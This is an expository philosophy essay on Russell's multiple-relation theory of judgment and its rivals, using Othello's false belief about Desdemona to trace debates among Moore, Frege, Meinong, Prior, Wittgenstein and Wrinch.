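On this view, a false proposition is a combination of concepts, just as a fact is, and differs from a fact only in how its concepts are related. Moore held that nobody can define which relations make a proposition true, and that we simply have to recognise them. He thought that defining truth by reference to what exists would be circular, because the definition would itself have to be a true proposition. It would also leave out truths like 2 + 2 = 4, which holds whether or not there are two of anything. He knew his theory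 would seem paradoxical, and even contemptible.

Russell adopted this view, and *The Judger in Russell's Theories of Judgment* (Falk 1997) dates his conversion to his reading of Moore's dissertation in 1898. He and Frege disagreed about it in their letters of 1904. Frege wrote that Mont Blanc, with its snowfields, is not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Russell answered that the mountain is part of the proposition, snowfields and all. He feared that otherwise we would know nothing about Mont Blanc itself. By 1905 he was saying, in a passage that Speaks quotes, that propositions have being but not existence, and that the mind can apprehend their complexity but cannot make it.

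Russell called true propositions *facts* and false ones *fictions*, and said that a belief is correct if its object is a fact and erroneous if its object is a fiction. But he did not explain what makes a proposition true. He wrote in 1904 that some propositions are true and some false, "just as some roses are red and ...". He saw that this made it puzzling why we should prefer to believe the true ones, since nobody is obliged to prefer red roses. According to Falk, he concluded that it is ethically bad to believe a false proposition. William James mocked the comparison with roses as a product of "diseased abstractionism".

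### Meinong's objectives

Russell made the comparison in a series of articles about the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong. Meinong distinguished the things a judgment is about, such as Desdemona and Cassio, from what the person judges to be so, which he called the judgment's *objective*. The objective of Othello's judgment is that Desdemona loves Cassio. It obtains if and only if she loves him.

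Meinong's objectives therefore resemble what philosophers now call states of affairs, and they differ from Russell's propositions when the belief is false. For Russell, the false proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same kind of being as any fact, whereas for Meinong an objective that does not obtain has no being at all, though Othello can still judge it. Meinong also held that people can think about things that do not exist, such as a golden mountain. His view avoids putting false objects into the world, but it relates Othello to something that is not there, so it is one of the views on which relations do not always need existing terms.

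### Russell changes his mind

According to Asay, Russell doubted by 1907 whether there were any fictions. He gave up the view in his *Philosophical Essays* (1910), where he used Meinong's term "objectives", although the theory he attacked was closer to his own earlier one. If somebody judges that Charles I died in his bed, the objective cannot be Charles I's death in his bed, since saying that there was such a death is just saying that he died there. So the objective must be something else, "that Charles I died in his bed".

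Russell found it hard to believe in whole propositions as objects of belief, because a phrase beginning with "that" seems incomplete until we add something like "I believe". He did not think this objection was decisive, and Frege's account of what such phrases refer to is one answer. He put more weight on the objection that false judgments would need objective falsehoods as their objects. He found this "almost incredible", because it seems there could be no falsehood "if there were no minds to make mistakes".

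Worse, he thought, the difference between truth and falsehood becomes inexplicable. We normally suppose that if Othello's belief is false, something is missing that would be there if it were true. On Russell's earlier view nothing is missing, because there is a proposition in either case, and we can say only that some propositions are of the true sort and others of the false sort. Asay thinks this is the more serious fault, since it puts facts and fictions on a par when they clearly are not.

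Russell also considered letting only true judgments have an object. But if judging is a relation to an object, Othello cannot judge without one. And if true judgments were relations to objects and false judgments were not, we could find out which of our judgments were true by examining them, which is obviously impossible. This second argument is not conclusive, since a difference between two states of mind need not be one that the thinker can detect. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1927) pointed out a possibility that Russell had missed. A true judgment and a false one could have the same fact as their object but stand in different relations to it. For example, those who judge that Caesar was murdered and those who judge that he was not would all be related to the fact that he was murdered. This gives every false belief an object, but it makes Othello's attitude to its object depend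 on whether Desdemona loves Cassio, even though believing is the same for him either way.

### Separating propositions from facts

The case against objective falsehoods is strong if propositions consist of things. On that view, the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio contains Desdemona, loving and Cassio, connected to one another. If loving connects Desdemona to Cassio, then she loves him, and the proposition is true. If loving does not connect them, it is hard to see what the false proposition is, apart from a list of three things. So Russell had good reason to worry about false propositions of the kind he had believed in.

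Frege's thoughts do not raise this worry. The thought that Desdemona loves Cassio consists of senses, which can fit together even if she loves nobody. Frege once wrote that a fact is a true thought, but the facts he meant also consist of senses. On his view, a false thought is no more surprising than a map that shows a bridge where there isn't one.

Frege's view still implies that a thought can be false without anyone thinking it, and he accepts this. He says that the thought before a jury is true or false whatever verdict the jurors reach. Russell's remark about minds is not a good argument against this. His own earlier distinction between a false proposition and an erroneous belief answers it, since only the erroneous belief needs someone to hold it. Anyone who accepts that there is an unthought truth about the number of pebbles on Brighton beach should also accept the corresponding falsehoods,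 since every proposition that gives a different number is false.

The remaining complaint is that truth is inexplicable. This applies to Frege in one respect, because he thought that nobody could define truth, but a philosopher can separate propositions from facts without agreeing with him about that. The proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio is true if she loves him and false if she doesn't, so something outside the proposition makes the difference. When it is false, the proposition exists but the fact does not. Asay observes that in 1904 Russell gave the objects of judgment two roles, being what we mean and being what makes our judgments true, without clearly separating the two. Russell did glimpse the separation, but he found it "very difficult to see what the proposition is" if it is not the fact.

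Moore came closer to it in the lectures where he discusses the brass band. He had formerly held that truth is a simple property of propositions, so that the fact that lions exist is just the proposition "that lions exist" having this property. He now objected that the fact does not seem to consist in that, since it surely has to do with lions and not with a property of a proposition that would be there even if there were no lions. This is a good objection to his old theory, but someone who distinguishes the fact from the proposition can agree with it.

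Moore also objected to the separation itself. He argued that to say there is a proposition but no fact, we have to conceive the fact as well as the proposition. We can therefore conceive something that is not there, so perhaps we can also believe without any object, in which case propositions are unnecessary. But denying that there is a fact need not involve a relation to that fact. Someone who says there is no bridge at a certain place is talking about the place and about bridges, and need not have a missing bridge in mind. In the same way, we can say that nothing in the world fits the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio. Moore admitted that he could not state his objection clearly and convincingly.

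So Russell's 1910 argument defeats the view that he and Moore had held, but not the whole-proposition view in general. Those who separate propositions from facts must then explain why a particular proposition is true if Desdemona loves Cassio and not, say, if lions exist. Moore had asked how a belief refers to a fact, and the same question now applies to propositions. Later philosophers disagree about whether propositions can have truth conditions by themselves or need thinkers to supply them.

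### Fearing that something is so

A different objection comes from grammar. If "that Desdemona loves Cassio" names a proposition, replacing it with "the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio" should leave the meaning much the same. This works with "believes", since if Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, he believes the proposition that she does. But if he fears that Desdemona loves Cassio, it doesn't follow that he fears the proposition. He fears losing his wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "holds", since somebody who holds that *p* does not hold the proposition that *p*. Perhaps, then, these clauses do not name propositions, even after "believes".

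The usual reply is that the verb changes its meaning. "Fears" followed by a "that" clause stands for an attitude people take to propositions, whereas "fears" followed by a noun means being afraid of something. Adding words after "explained" can also change its meaning. If Emilia explained *that* she had given Iago the handkerchief, she told people about it, but if she explained *the fact that* she had given it to him, she said why she did it. One can notice this difference without taking any view about propositions.

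But the reply is incomplete, because it does not explain why the change happens with many verbs. Those who reject propositions have a similar problem. In the contemporary philosopher Friederike Moltmann's theory, belief relates people to the constituents of what they believe, and propositions exist only because people have such attitudes. The Encyclopedia argues that she too would have to say that "holds" changes its meaning, and explain why it does so before "the proposition that *p*" and not before "that *p*". If so, the objection from substitution does not favor either side.

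### Prior's proposal

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior made a more radical suggestion in *Objects of Thought*, published in 1971 after his death. He divided the sentence about Othello as "Othello / believes that / Desdemona loves Cassio", rather than the more natural "Othello / believes / that Desdemona loves Cassio". "Believes that" then makes a sentence out of a name and a sentence, just as "kisses" makes one out of two names and "and" makes one out of two sentences. On this account "Desdemona loves Cassio" doesn't need to name anything in the report of Othello's belief, any more than it does in "It is not the case that Desdemona loves Cassio". The difficulty about fearing also disappears, because there is no longer a name that anyone could replace with "the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio".

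Prior can accept the inference about Iago too. He reads the premise as "For every *p*, if Iago says that *p*, then Othello believes that *p*", where *p* marks the place of a sentence rather than a name. Substituting "Desdemona loves Cassio" for *p* gives the conclusion. He can also say, as Russell could not after 1910, that there are unthought truths: for some *p*, *p*, and nobody has ever thought that *p*.

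Critics doubt that Prior can use "for every *p*" in this way without bringing propositions back. The American philosopher W. V. Quine held that "for every" and "there is" always concern objects of some kind. If so, there must be objects for *p* to range over, and propositions are the obvious candidates. Prior replied that in everyday language we generalise in other ways. If Cassio is handsome and Iago is not, then there is something that Cassio is and Iago is not, namely handsome, but "handsome" doesn't name an object. Likewise, "There is something Othello believes" need not mean that he is related to an object. Quine's followers will say that this "something" is a property, so the dispute is about whether we can generalise without talking about objects. If we can, neither the inference nor the unthought truths prove that there are propositions.

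Another objection is that no sentence follows the verb when we say that Othello believes Iago's story, or that many mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture. Russell conceded in 1918 that "you have to say you believe propositions", as the Encyclopedia notes. Prior can paraphrase the second example as "for some *p*, Goldbach conjectured that *p*, and many mathematicians believe that *p*". This is reasonable, but he needs other paraphrases for other cases, whereas the whole-proposition view needs none.

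On Prior's proposal, Othello believes falsely if, for some *p*, he believes that *p* and it is not the case that *p*. This is a simple definition of false belief, but it does not explain what believing consists in. When Moore recommended doing without propositions, he noticed the same gap and called his own theory "only a negative" one. Even if "believes that" does not stand for a relation between Othello and a proposition, something about Othello must make his belief one about Desdemona and Cassio rather than Emilia and Iago.

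## Belief as a relation to several things: Russell's theory

In 1910, Russell argued that Othello's belief is about Desdemona and Cassio because it relates him directly to both. He still thought that believing is a relation and that the terms of a relation must exist, but he no longer assumed that there must be one thing that Othello believes. According to Asay, this assumption had forced Russell to choose between two unattractive views, that a false belief has no object and that its object is an objective falsehood. Without that assumption, he could reject both views.

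### Relations with more than two terms

Some relations have more than two terms, although it is easy to assume that all of them, like kissing, have just two. Russell's first counterexample is "between". York lies between London and Edinburgh, but if the world contained only two places, neither could lie between others. Another is jealousy, which requires three people.

In *Philosophical Essays*, Russell argues that Othello's jealousy must relate him to Desdemona and Cassio, who both exist, rather than to Desdemona's love for Cassio. That love does not exist, so Othello could not be jealous if jealousy had only two terms, the jealous person and the love he resents.

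Russell calls a relation *multiple* if the simplest propositions in which it occurs have more than two terms, and *dual* if they have only two. He insists that a multiple relation can't be reduced to several dual ones. For example, if A loved B in May and hated him in June, loving joins A, B and May in a single relation. We can't replace it with separate relations between A and B, A and May, and B and May.

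### The four terms of Othello's belief

On the whole-proposition view, Othello's belief has the form

B(Othello, *p*),

where B is believing and *p* is the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio. Russell's analysis is

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

On Russell's theory, when Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, a single instance of believing joins four terms: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. It does not consist of three separate relations between Othello and each of the other terms. Russell grants that Othello must be conscious of each of them, but that isn't enough for the belief. If Othello believed only that Desdemona pities Cassio and that Emilia loves Iago, he would have Desdemona, loving and Cassio in mind, but he would not believe that Desdemona loves Cassio.

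If Desdemona loved Cassio, loving would connect her to him. In Othello's belief that she does, loving is only one of the things connected, and believing connects them. *Truth and Falsehood* compares loving in this role to "a brick in the structure, not the cement". Plato left open what joins Theaetetus and flying in the thought that he flies, if they are not joined in the world. Russell's answer is that the act of believing joins them. Speaks notes that Russell had never properly explained what unifies a proposition, and that the act of judging now looked as if it might unify it.

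The order of the terms matters because other beliefs would have the same four constituents, such as a belief of Othello's that Cassio loves Desdemona, or a belief of Cassio's that Desdemona loves Othello, which is B(Cassio, Desdemona, loving, Othello). In 1912 Russell says that believing, like other relations, has a direction, or "sense", that puts its terms in an order. The order of the names in the formula represents that order.

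Other beliefs have a different number of terms. If Othello believes that York is between London and Edinburgh, his belief relates him to three cities and to the relation "between", so the belief has five terms, including Othello.

### What makes the belief true or false

Russell thought that whenever a relation holds, it unites its terms into a complex whole. If Othello loves Desdemona, then the complex whole "Othello's love for Desdemona" exists. Since believing is also a relation, Othello's believing that Desdemona loves Cassio is a complex whole too, and it exists whether or not he is right.

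His belief is true if there is another complex that consists only of Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in the order they have in the belief. Loving would be the cement in this complex, which Russell calls the *fact corresponding to the belief*. If there is no such complex, the belief is false.

To see how this differs from the two-place analysis, suppose that Othello also believes that Bianca loves Cassio. In the play she does, so this belief is true, and the *p* in B(Othello, *p*) can be the fact itself, Bianca's love for Cassio. But his belief about Desdemona is false, so there is no fact for *p* to be. Either Othello has nothing to be related to, or *p* is an objective falsehood.

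Russell analyses Othello's true belief that Bianca loves Cassio as B(Othello, Bianca, loving, Cassio). The belief is true because Bianca, loving and Cassio form a complex, her love for him. He analyses Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio as B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio). Desdemona and Cassio exist, and there is such a relation as loving, so this belief has all its terms too. Only the complex, Desdemona's love for Cassio, is missing, and since that complex isn't a term of the belief, Othello can have the belief without it.

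Both beliefs therefore have the same structure, and Othello can't discover which of them is true by examining his own mind. But the world differs between the two cases, whereas on Russell's earlier theory a false proposition was as real as a true one. Russell can also tell Moore which missing fact corresponds to each false belief. Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in that order, determine which complex would make Othello's belief true, even though that complex doesn't exist.

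The theory also explains how truth can depend on minds in one way and not in another. If nobody believed anything, there would be no beliefs to be true or false. But the complex that would make Othello's belief true consists only of Desdemona, loving and Cassio. Neither Othello nor his believing is part of it, so whether the belief is true does not depend on him. Russell mentions two exceptions. A belief may be about the believer, as when Othello believes that Desdemona loves him. Othello is then part of the corresponding fact, but as the person she loves, not as the believer. People can also make some of their beliefs about the future true. A man who believes that he will catch his train can run for it, but catching the train is still what makes his belief true.

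Russell thought that his theory explained why perception is free from error but belief is not. When he sees a knife to the left of a book on his table, he perceives one complex object, the knife-to-left-of-book. Perceiving is therefore a dual relation, between him and that complex, and it can't hold unless the complex exists. If he then analyses what he sees and judges that the knife is to the left of the book, he has the knife, the book and the spatial relation before his mind separately, though at the same time. Such a judgment must be true if it comes from the perception by analysis alone, but Russell admits that we can never be quite certain that we have added nothing.

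This gives Russell a reply to Socrates' comparison of believing with seeing. He can accept that seeing needs a single existing object but deny that believing does, because believing is a different kind of relation. His claim that perception is never wrong depends on his view that we perceive sense-data, which many philosophers reject. They could still accept his account of belief, which doesn't require perception to be infallible.

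### How the theory changed

Russell (1907) first tried out a version of this theory at the end of *On the Nature of Truth*, a paper he wrote mainly to attack the coherence theory. The terms in this version were ideas in the believer's mind, as Carey (2003) explains in *The Development of Russell's Diagrams for Judgment*. A belief consists of several related ideas, and it is true if the objects of those ideas are related in a corresponding way. If they aren't, Russell wrote, the belief is "belief in nothing", but it is not "thinking of nothing", because the believer is still thinking of the objects. This is a good answer to the old argument that someone who believes what is not believes nothing, and so does not believe at all.

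Russell also hoped that the theory would avoid certain paradoxes. When a man believes that all his beliefs are mistaken, and all his other beliefs are in fact mistaken, this belief is true if it is mistaken and mistaken if it is true. The theory denies that a belief is a single thing, so the man's belief would not be one of the things that his word "all" covers. But Russell also thought the theory "very likely open to fatal objections", and in 1907 he did not choose between it and his older view. When he reprinted the paper in 1910, he left out the section on belief and wrote a new essay in its place.

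In the 1910 essay, Russell replaces ideas with the things themselves as the terms. Carey quotes his reason from a later manuscript, where Russell says that in judging he believes that actual objects are related, and that this does not consist in his ideas of them being related. Othello worries about a relation between Desdemona and Cassio, not between his ideas of them. Those ideas could be related in many ways without Desdemona loving anyone.

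The 1910 essay distinguishes the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona by giving loving a direction. Othello must have loving before his mind "as proceeding from" Desdemona to Cassio, and the fact that would make his belief true must contain loving with the same direction. But loving is meant to be only one of the things that believing joins. If it already runs from Desdemona to Cassio, it seems to connect them already, and then she loves him and the belief cannot be false. Russell withdrew this proposal in a letter of 1911 and said that judging alone may arrange the terms. The theory in his 1912 book includes this correction, with believing supplying the order.

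The next version is in *Theory of Knowledge*, a book that Russell began in 1913. It adds a *logical form* to the terms and deals first with understanding a proposition, which a person can do without believing it. Russell's example is understanding that A and B are similar, for which Carey gives the formula

U{S, A, B, similarity, R(*x*, *y*)}.

U is understanding, S is the person who understands, and R(*x*, *y*) is the form of any fact in which one thing is related to another. In words, the form is "something has some relation to something".

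The form was meant to explain how a thinker combines the things he is thinking about. To think that A is similar to B, he can think of them as fitting the general pattern "something has some relation to something", with A as the first thing, similarity as the relation and B as the second thing. He can't combine them by making A similar to B, because thinking doesn't change whether they are similar. Othello can use this pattern even though Desdemona does not love Cassio, because plenty of other things are related to one another.

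Starting with understanding also let Russell describe Othello's state of mind when Iago first drops his hints. Othello understands the suggestion that Desdemona loves Cassio before he believes it. On this account, he first stands in the relation of understanding to Desdemona, loving, Cassio and the form, and later stands in the relation of believing to the same things.

The example of similarity avoids the question of order, since A is similar to B if and only if B is similar to A. Carey points out that by this time Russell denied both that relations such as loving have a direction and that judging can put things in order. He now distinguished the two beliefs about Desdemona and Cassio by the position each person would have in a complex. Roughly, Othello believes that there is a complex in which Desdemona is the lover and Cassio the beloved.

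Russell tried another version in some notes that survive with the manuscript. Carey thinks the notes show him struggling to fit his theory to the ideas of Ludwig Wittgenstein, then his student. Russell again dropped the form, and this time he replaced it with a "neutral fact". He suggested that Desdemona, loving and Cassio are always related somehow in this neutral fact, whether or not she loves him. If she does, the neutral fact is part of a positive fact, and if she doesn't, it is part of a negative one. We understand the proposition by perceiving the neutral fact, and we judge by asserting either the positive fact or the negative one. This would explain what holds Desdemona, loving and Cassio together in thought. But a neutral fact that exists either way looks very much like the single object of belief that Russell had been trying to do without.

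Russell never finished the book. Murray says that Russell came to think it fundamentally flawed while writing it, and that Wittgenstein played a central role in his abandoning it. It was the only book-length philosophical manuscript Russell left unpublished in his lifetime.

### Acquaintance and descriptions

The formula B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio) is simpler than Russell's considered view, because it treats Desdemona and Cassio as things Othello is directly aware of. Russell called direct awareness *acquaintance*, and he held that whatever a person is acquainted with must exist. In a passage from the 1913 manuscript, quoted in the mailing-list post *Inquiry Into Inquiry • Understanding 1*, he says that the objects in an act of understanding are exactly the ones a person must be acquainted with to understand the proposition. They can't include a complex formed by the objects, since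 the objects may not form one. But the objects themselves must all be part of the act, because otherwise a person could, at least in theory, understand the proposition without being acquainted with them.

This requirement ensures that every term of a belief exists. If Othello could have a belief with Desdemona as a term when there was no such person, believing would sometimes be a relation to what does not exist, and the original problem would return. But the requirement also rules out Desdemona when she does exist, because Othello is acquainted with the sound of her voice but not with her. Carey points out that everyday people and objects cannot be terms of a judgment for Russell, because they may not exist. Only the data of direct experience qualify, namely sense-data and *universals* (properties and relations such as loving).

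Russell used his 1905 *theory of descriptions* to explain how Othello can nevertheless have beliefs about Desdemona. On this theory, "The woman Othello married loves Cassio" means that exactly one woman married Othello, and that she loves Cassio. The description "the woman Othello married" does not stand for Desdemona, and she is not a constituent of the proposition. So someone can understand the proposition without being acquainted with her, as long as he is acquainted with the constituents that remain after analysis. Othello himself might think of Desdemona as the person who is producing this voice, and of Cassio by a similar description. He would then believe that exactly one person is producing this voice, that exactly one person fits the other description, and that the first loves the second. Russell can analyse beliefs about Vulcan, which nobody could be acquainted with, in the same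 way.

Landini (1991), in *A New Interpretation of Russell's Multiple-Relation Theory of Judgment*, argues that the theory of judgment is a direct application of the theory of descriptions. On this reading, the clause "that Desdemona loves Cassio" is a disguised description of a complex. The phrase "Desdemona's sister" seems to stand for someone, but we understand it even though Desdemona is an only child. In the same way, we can understand the clause even though there is no complex for it to describe. Landini thinks this treatment of clauses also gave Russell his philosophical explanation of the hierarchy in *Principia Mathematica* (1910), which sorts propositions into levels to block paradoxes like that of the man who believes that all his beliefs are mistaken.

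Descriptions, however, make Othello's belief harder to fit into Russell's formula. If he believes that exactly one person is producing this voice, and so on, his belief is general and joins several claims with "and". The four-term formula is right only for much simpler beliefs, in which someone believes that one thing he is acquainted with has a relation to another, such as the belief that this patch of colour is to the left of that one. To complete his account of Othello, Russell would have had to explain how somebody can believe that there is exactly one thing of a certain kind, and how he can believe several claims joined together. *Theory of Knowledge* was to have a third part on "molecular propositional thought", thought that combines simpler propositions with words such as "and" and "if". According to Tully, Russell almost certainly never wrote it. So the book also leaves out Frege's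 example of the jurors, who have to understand "the accused was in Rome" as part of an "if" sentence when none of them believes it.

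## Objections to Russell's theory, and attempts to repair it

Russell never settled how Othello can think of Desdemona, loving and Cassio together without making Desdemona love Cassio. Most objections to his theory start from this difficulty.

### Who loves whom

The belief that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same constituents as the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona. The whole-proposition view can distinguish the two beliefs because they have different propositions as their objects, but the constituents view has to distinguish them in some other way. This is the *order problem*. Griffin, in *Wittgenstein's criticism of Russell's theory of judgment*, thinks it led Russell from each version of his theory to the next.

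In 1910 Russell answered that loving has a direction within the belief. G. F. Stout, who had been Russell's tutor at Cambridge, objected that a relation has a direction only when it relates things, and that loving does not relate anything in Othello's belief.

In 1912 Russell held that believing puts the constituents of a belief in order. Stout objected that Othello would then have to be aware of his own believing. Griffin answers, rightly, that a person can notice a difference without noticing what produces it. *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject* (van der Schaar 2025) recounts Stout's other objection, that Othello's belief concerns the real Desdemona and the real Cassio, so if believing arranged them, Othello would make Desdemona love Cassio. Russell came to agree, writing in 1913 that if two things are not similar, "no amount of thinking can force them to become united".

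This was not a good reason to give up the 1912 answer. Othello's being jealous of Cassio over Desdemona differs from his being jealous of Desdemona over Cassio because the same three people come in a different order, and neither order requires anybody to love anybody. Believing could likewise have one place for the lover and another for the beloved, without loving actually relating the two. But the 1912 answer doesn't explain why the belief with Desdemona in a certain place is true if she loves Cassio, and not if he loves her. Calling it "the lover's place" asserts this connection without explaining it.

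The logical form that Russell added in 1913 does not help here, since both beliefs have the form "something has some relation to something". But he noticed that some relations allow their terms only one order. For example, a person can be a member of a class of people, but the class can't be a member of the person. This is why his 1913 analysis has Othello believe that there is a complex with Desdemona as the lover and Cassio as the beloved. "Being the lover in" relates a person to a complex, and no complex can be the lover in a person, so these terms also have only one possible order.

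On this account, Othello's belief contains two claims, that Desdemona is the lover in a certain complex and that Cassio is the beloved in it. Connelly (2012), in *On "Props", Wittgenstein's June 1913 Letter, and Russell's "Paralysis"*, reports an objection by Christopher Pincock. The reversed belief, that Cassio loves Desdemona, has the same ultimate constituents: two people, two roles and a complex. To tell the beliefs apart, Russell has to pair Desdemona with the lover's role inside the belief. But if she loves nobody, there is no such thing as her being the lover in that complex, and the pair is a false proposition of the kind Russell wanted to avoid. If he drops the pairs, the order problem returns. According to Connelly, Russell recognised the difficulty about twenty pages before the manuscript of *Theory of Knowledge* ends.

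### Loving Desdemonas Cassio

If loving is just one of the things that believing relates, it seems that something else could take its place. Othello could then judge that loving Desdemonas Cassio, with Desdemona where the relation should be. That would not be a false belief, because nothing could make it true. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, from notes of September 1913, is the judgment that "this table penholders the book". In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), at 5.5422, he says that a correct account of judging must show that it is "impossible for a judgement to be a piece of nonsense", and that Russell's theory does not do this.

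Wittgenstein had begun to press the point before Russell started writing *Theory of Knowledge*. Griffin reconstructs what happened from Wittgenstein's letters and Russell's letters to his lover, Lady Ottoline Morrell. In January 1913 Wittgenstein wrote that if "mortality" is a name, as "Socrates" is, nothing prevents us from swapping the two to get "Mortality is Socrates". In May he brought Russell a refutation of the theory Russell "used to hold", and Russell thought the necessary correction was "not very serious". On 26 May Russell showed him a crucial part of the new book. Wittgenstein said that he had tried this view himself and it wouldn't work. Russell could not understand the objection and found Wittgenstein very inarticulate, but told Morrell he felt in his bones that Wittgenstein "must be right".

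In June Wittgenstein wrote that he could now state the objection exactly: if we correctly analyse the proposition that A judges that *a* has the relation R to *b*, it must follow without any other premise that *a* either has R to *b* or does not. On the night of 19 June Russell told Morrell that he had felt ready for suicide that day. He traced everything that had lately gone wrong with him to Wittgenstein's attack. On 22 July Wittgenstein replied that he was sorry his objection "paralyses you", and added that only a correct theory of propositions could remove it.

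In the June letter, Wittgenstein seems to be asking for an analysis of judging that guarantees, by itself, that what a person judges makes sense. This would explain why he demands that "Desdemona loves Cassio or she doesn't" follow from the judgment, even though truths of logic follow from any premise. The sentence is a truth of logic only if "Desdemona loves Cassio" makes sense. We can't conclude, for example, that the table either penholders the book or doesn't.

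### What paralysed Russell?

Scholars disagree about why this hurt Russell so much. Stephen Sommerville and Griffin connect it with the theory of types in *Principia Mathematica*. On that theory, things divide into individuals, properties and relations of individuals, properties of those, and so on, and a sentence makes sense only if its parts are of suitable types. To exclude nonsense, Russell would have to add that Desdemona and Cassio are individuals and that loving is a relation between individuals. But that would be another judgment, of a higher level than the one about Desdemona and Cassio. Since Russell defines higher-level judgments in *Principia* by means of lower ones, he cannot use them to explain the simplest judgments.

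This reading explains Wittgenstein's phrase about another premise. It also explains Russell's paralysis, because the foundations of *Principia* would be at stake. Russell could not simply allow that people can judge nonsense, because he wanted to obtain propositions by abstraction from judgments. Nonsensical judgments would then have given him nonsensical propositions, which the theory of types forbids.

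Stevens (2003), in *Re-examining Russell's Paralysis*, objects that this confuses two hierarchies. The theory of judgment was meant to explain what Russell called *orders*. "Cassio is mortal" has one sort of truth, and "Everything is mortal" has a second sort, which consists in all its instances having the first. Russell and his co-author Whitehead derived *types*, however, from the nature of functions such as "*x* is mortal", which are incomplete until something takes the place of *x*. Russell needed only types to exclude nonsense, so he could have relied on them without arguing in a circle.

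Stevens offers a different explanation. Russell wanted everything that exists to be of one logical type, with type distinctions only among symbols. But the terms of a judgment are things, not words. If judging has to treat loving differently from Desdemona, the difference must lie in the things themselves, which Russell had designed the theory to avoid. Stevens cites a 1924 letter in which Frank Ramsey told Wittgenstein that Russell now seemed to accept only one point from all of Wittgenstein's work, that it is nonsense to put an adjective where a noun ought to be. The explanation accounts well for Russell's reaction but less well for Wittgenstein's words. Connelly complains that it does not identify the extra premise or show why the logical form failed to help.

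Connelly keeps the premise that Sommerville and Griffin found but drops the clash with types. He takes Wittgenstein's point to be about inference. A truth of logic should follow from any well-formed proposition without an added premise, and Russell's theory requires one. This reading stays closest to the letter, but it makes the objection seem too mild to explain why Russell would think of suicide. Connelly also has Russell setting the manuscript aside for good on 8 June, about a week before the letter came, whereas Griffin thinks he abandoned the book only in the third week of June. If Connelly is right, the letter can't be what stopped the work, though Wittgenstein may have put into words there what he had failed to express on 26 May. The notes in which Russell replaced the form with a "neutral fact" fit this chronology. He wrote their first page on the back of a rejected sheet, which Connelly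 dates to 24 May, so they may be his attempt to answer the May objection.

Peter Hanks, whose reading Connelly also discusses, thinks that the objection was about unity rather than types, since Russell could easily have answered an objection about types by saying that judging relates only things of the right kinds. On Hanks's reading, what a person judges must be true or false, and a collection of things is neither. This makes sense of a remark in the notes of 1913, that when we say that A judges something, we have to mention a whole proposition. It also fits the June letter, since "either *p* or not *p*" needs a *p* that someone could deny, and nobody can deny a collection such as Desdemona, loving and Cassio.

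Connelly replies that in the same passage Wittgenstein complains about mentioning the constituents and the form "but not in the proper order", so order was part of Wittgenstein's point. That seems right. Connelly also says that Russell had already considered and rejected the easy defence. But Russell had rejected the idea that judging *unites* its terms, and one can limit which terms judging relates without holding that it unites them.

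Hanks's reading comes closest to explaining why Wittgenstein thought Russell needed a new theory of propositions rather than a better list of restrictions, though no reading explains everything.

### Guarded places

In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch, who had studied logic with Russell, published an easy defence of his theory, which Felappi (2021) examines in *It is quite conceivable that judgment is a very complicated phenomenon*. Wrinch held that each place in the judging relation can be filled only by things of a certain type. If Inge judges something about Adrian and Beatrix, the remaining place can be filled by loving, which is a relation, but not by Carl, who is a person, so Inge cannot judge that Adrian Carls Beatrix.

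Wrinch's restriction may seem too convenient, but holders of the whole-proposition view need one too, because they think that Desdemona, loving and Cassio can form a proposition and that Desdemona, Iago and Cassio can't. If they can treat their restriction as a basic fact about propositions, Wrinch can treat hers as a basic fact about judging.

Griffin has suggested in another paper that a good theory should allow that people can judge nonsense. A paranoid man might believe that the prime numbers are persecuting him or that a teapot sneered at him. Felappi answers that the belief about the teapot is not nonsense of the relevant kind. A teapot, like a person, is an individual, and "The teapot sneered at me" is false for the same sort of reason as "The waiter sneered at me" when the waiter did not sneer.

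Felappi finds a harder objection in Robert Trueman's work. If the restricted place takes a relation as something we can name, as with the noun "loving", then putting Iago there instead should produce a falsehood, not nonsense. If the place takes a verb functioning as a verb, such as "loves", the verb needs a subject and an object, and supplying them gives "Desdemona loves Cassio", which is a whole proposition. Wrinch had anticipated the second half of this objection. She thought that only "a lingering belief in the unity of propositions" makes people feel that the verb must play a special role in a judgment. As Felappi presents her view, loving can fill the place because of its type, regardless of what it does there. This view is consistent and keeps the theory from collapsing into its rival, but Felappi admits that Wrinch does not explain what it is for a type to restrict what can fill a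 blank space.

### Counting the terms

Beliefs that are more complicated than Othello's raise a different difficulty. Suppose that words such as "not" and "and" also contribute a term each.

| What Othello believes | Terms of the relation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Desdemona loves Cassio | Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio | 4 |
| Desdemona does not love Cassio | Othello, *not*, Desdemona, loving, Cassio | 5 |
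| Desdemona loves Cassio and Emilia pities Iago | Othello, *and*, Desdemona, loving, Cassio, Emilia, pitying, Iago | 8 |
| Everyone loves Cassio | Othello, *everyone*, loving, Cassio | 4 |

Kissing always takes two terms and "between" always takes three, but the number of terms believing takes seems to vary with the kind of belief. Even when the number is the same, the places take different kinds of term. The belief that everyone loves Cassio has four terms, as does the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio, but "everyone" does not stand for a person who could be the lover. The belief that York lies between London and Edinburgh has five, as does the belief that Desdemona does not love Cassio, but it has three cities where the belief about Desdemona has *not* and two people.

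The extra terms for "if" and "or" can't be left out. Wrinch saw that if Inge's belief related her only to Adrian, coming, Beatrix and going, nobody could tell whether she believed "If Adrian comes, Beatrix goes" or "Adrian comes or Beatrix goes". General beliefs also raise the order problem again in a new form. "Everyone loves someone" can mean that each person loves somebody, or that there is one person whom they all love. "Everyone" is on the lover's side in both cases, so assigning the roles of lover and beloved does not distinguish the two beliefs. In *Principia* Russell could use the truth of its instances to say when a general judgment is true. That does not settle what Othello is related to when he makes such a judgment, since he has never heard of most of the instances.

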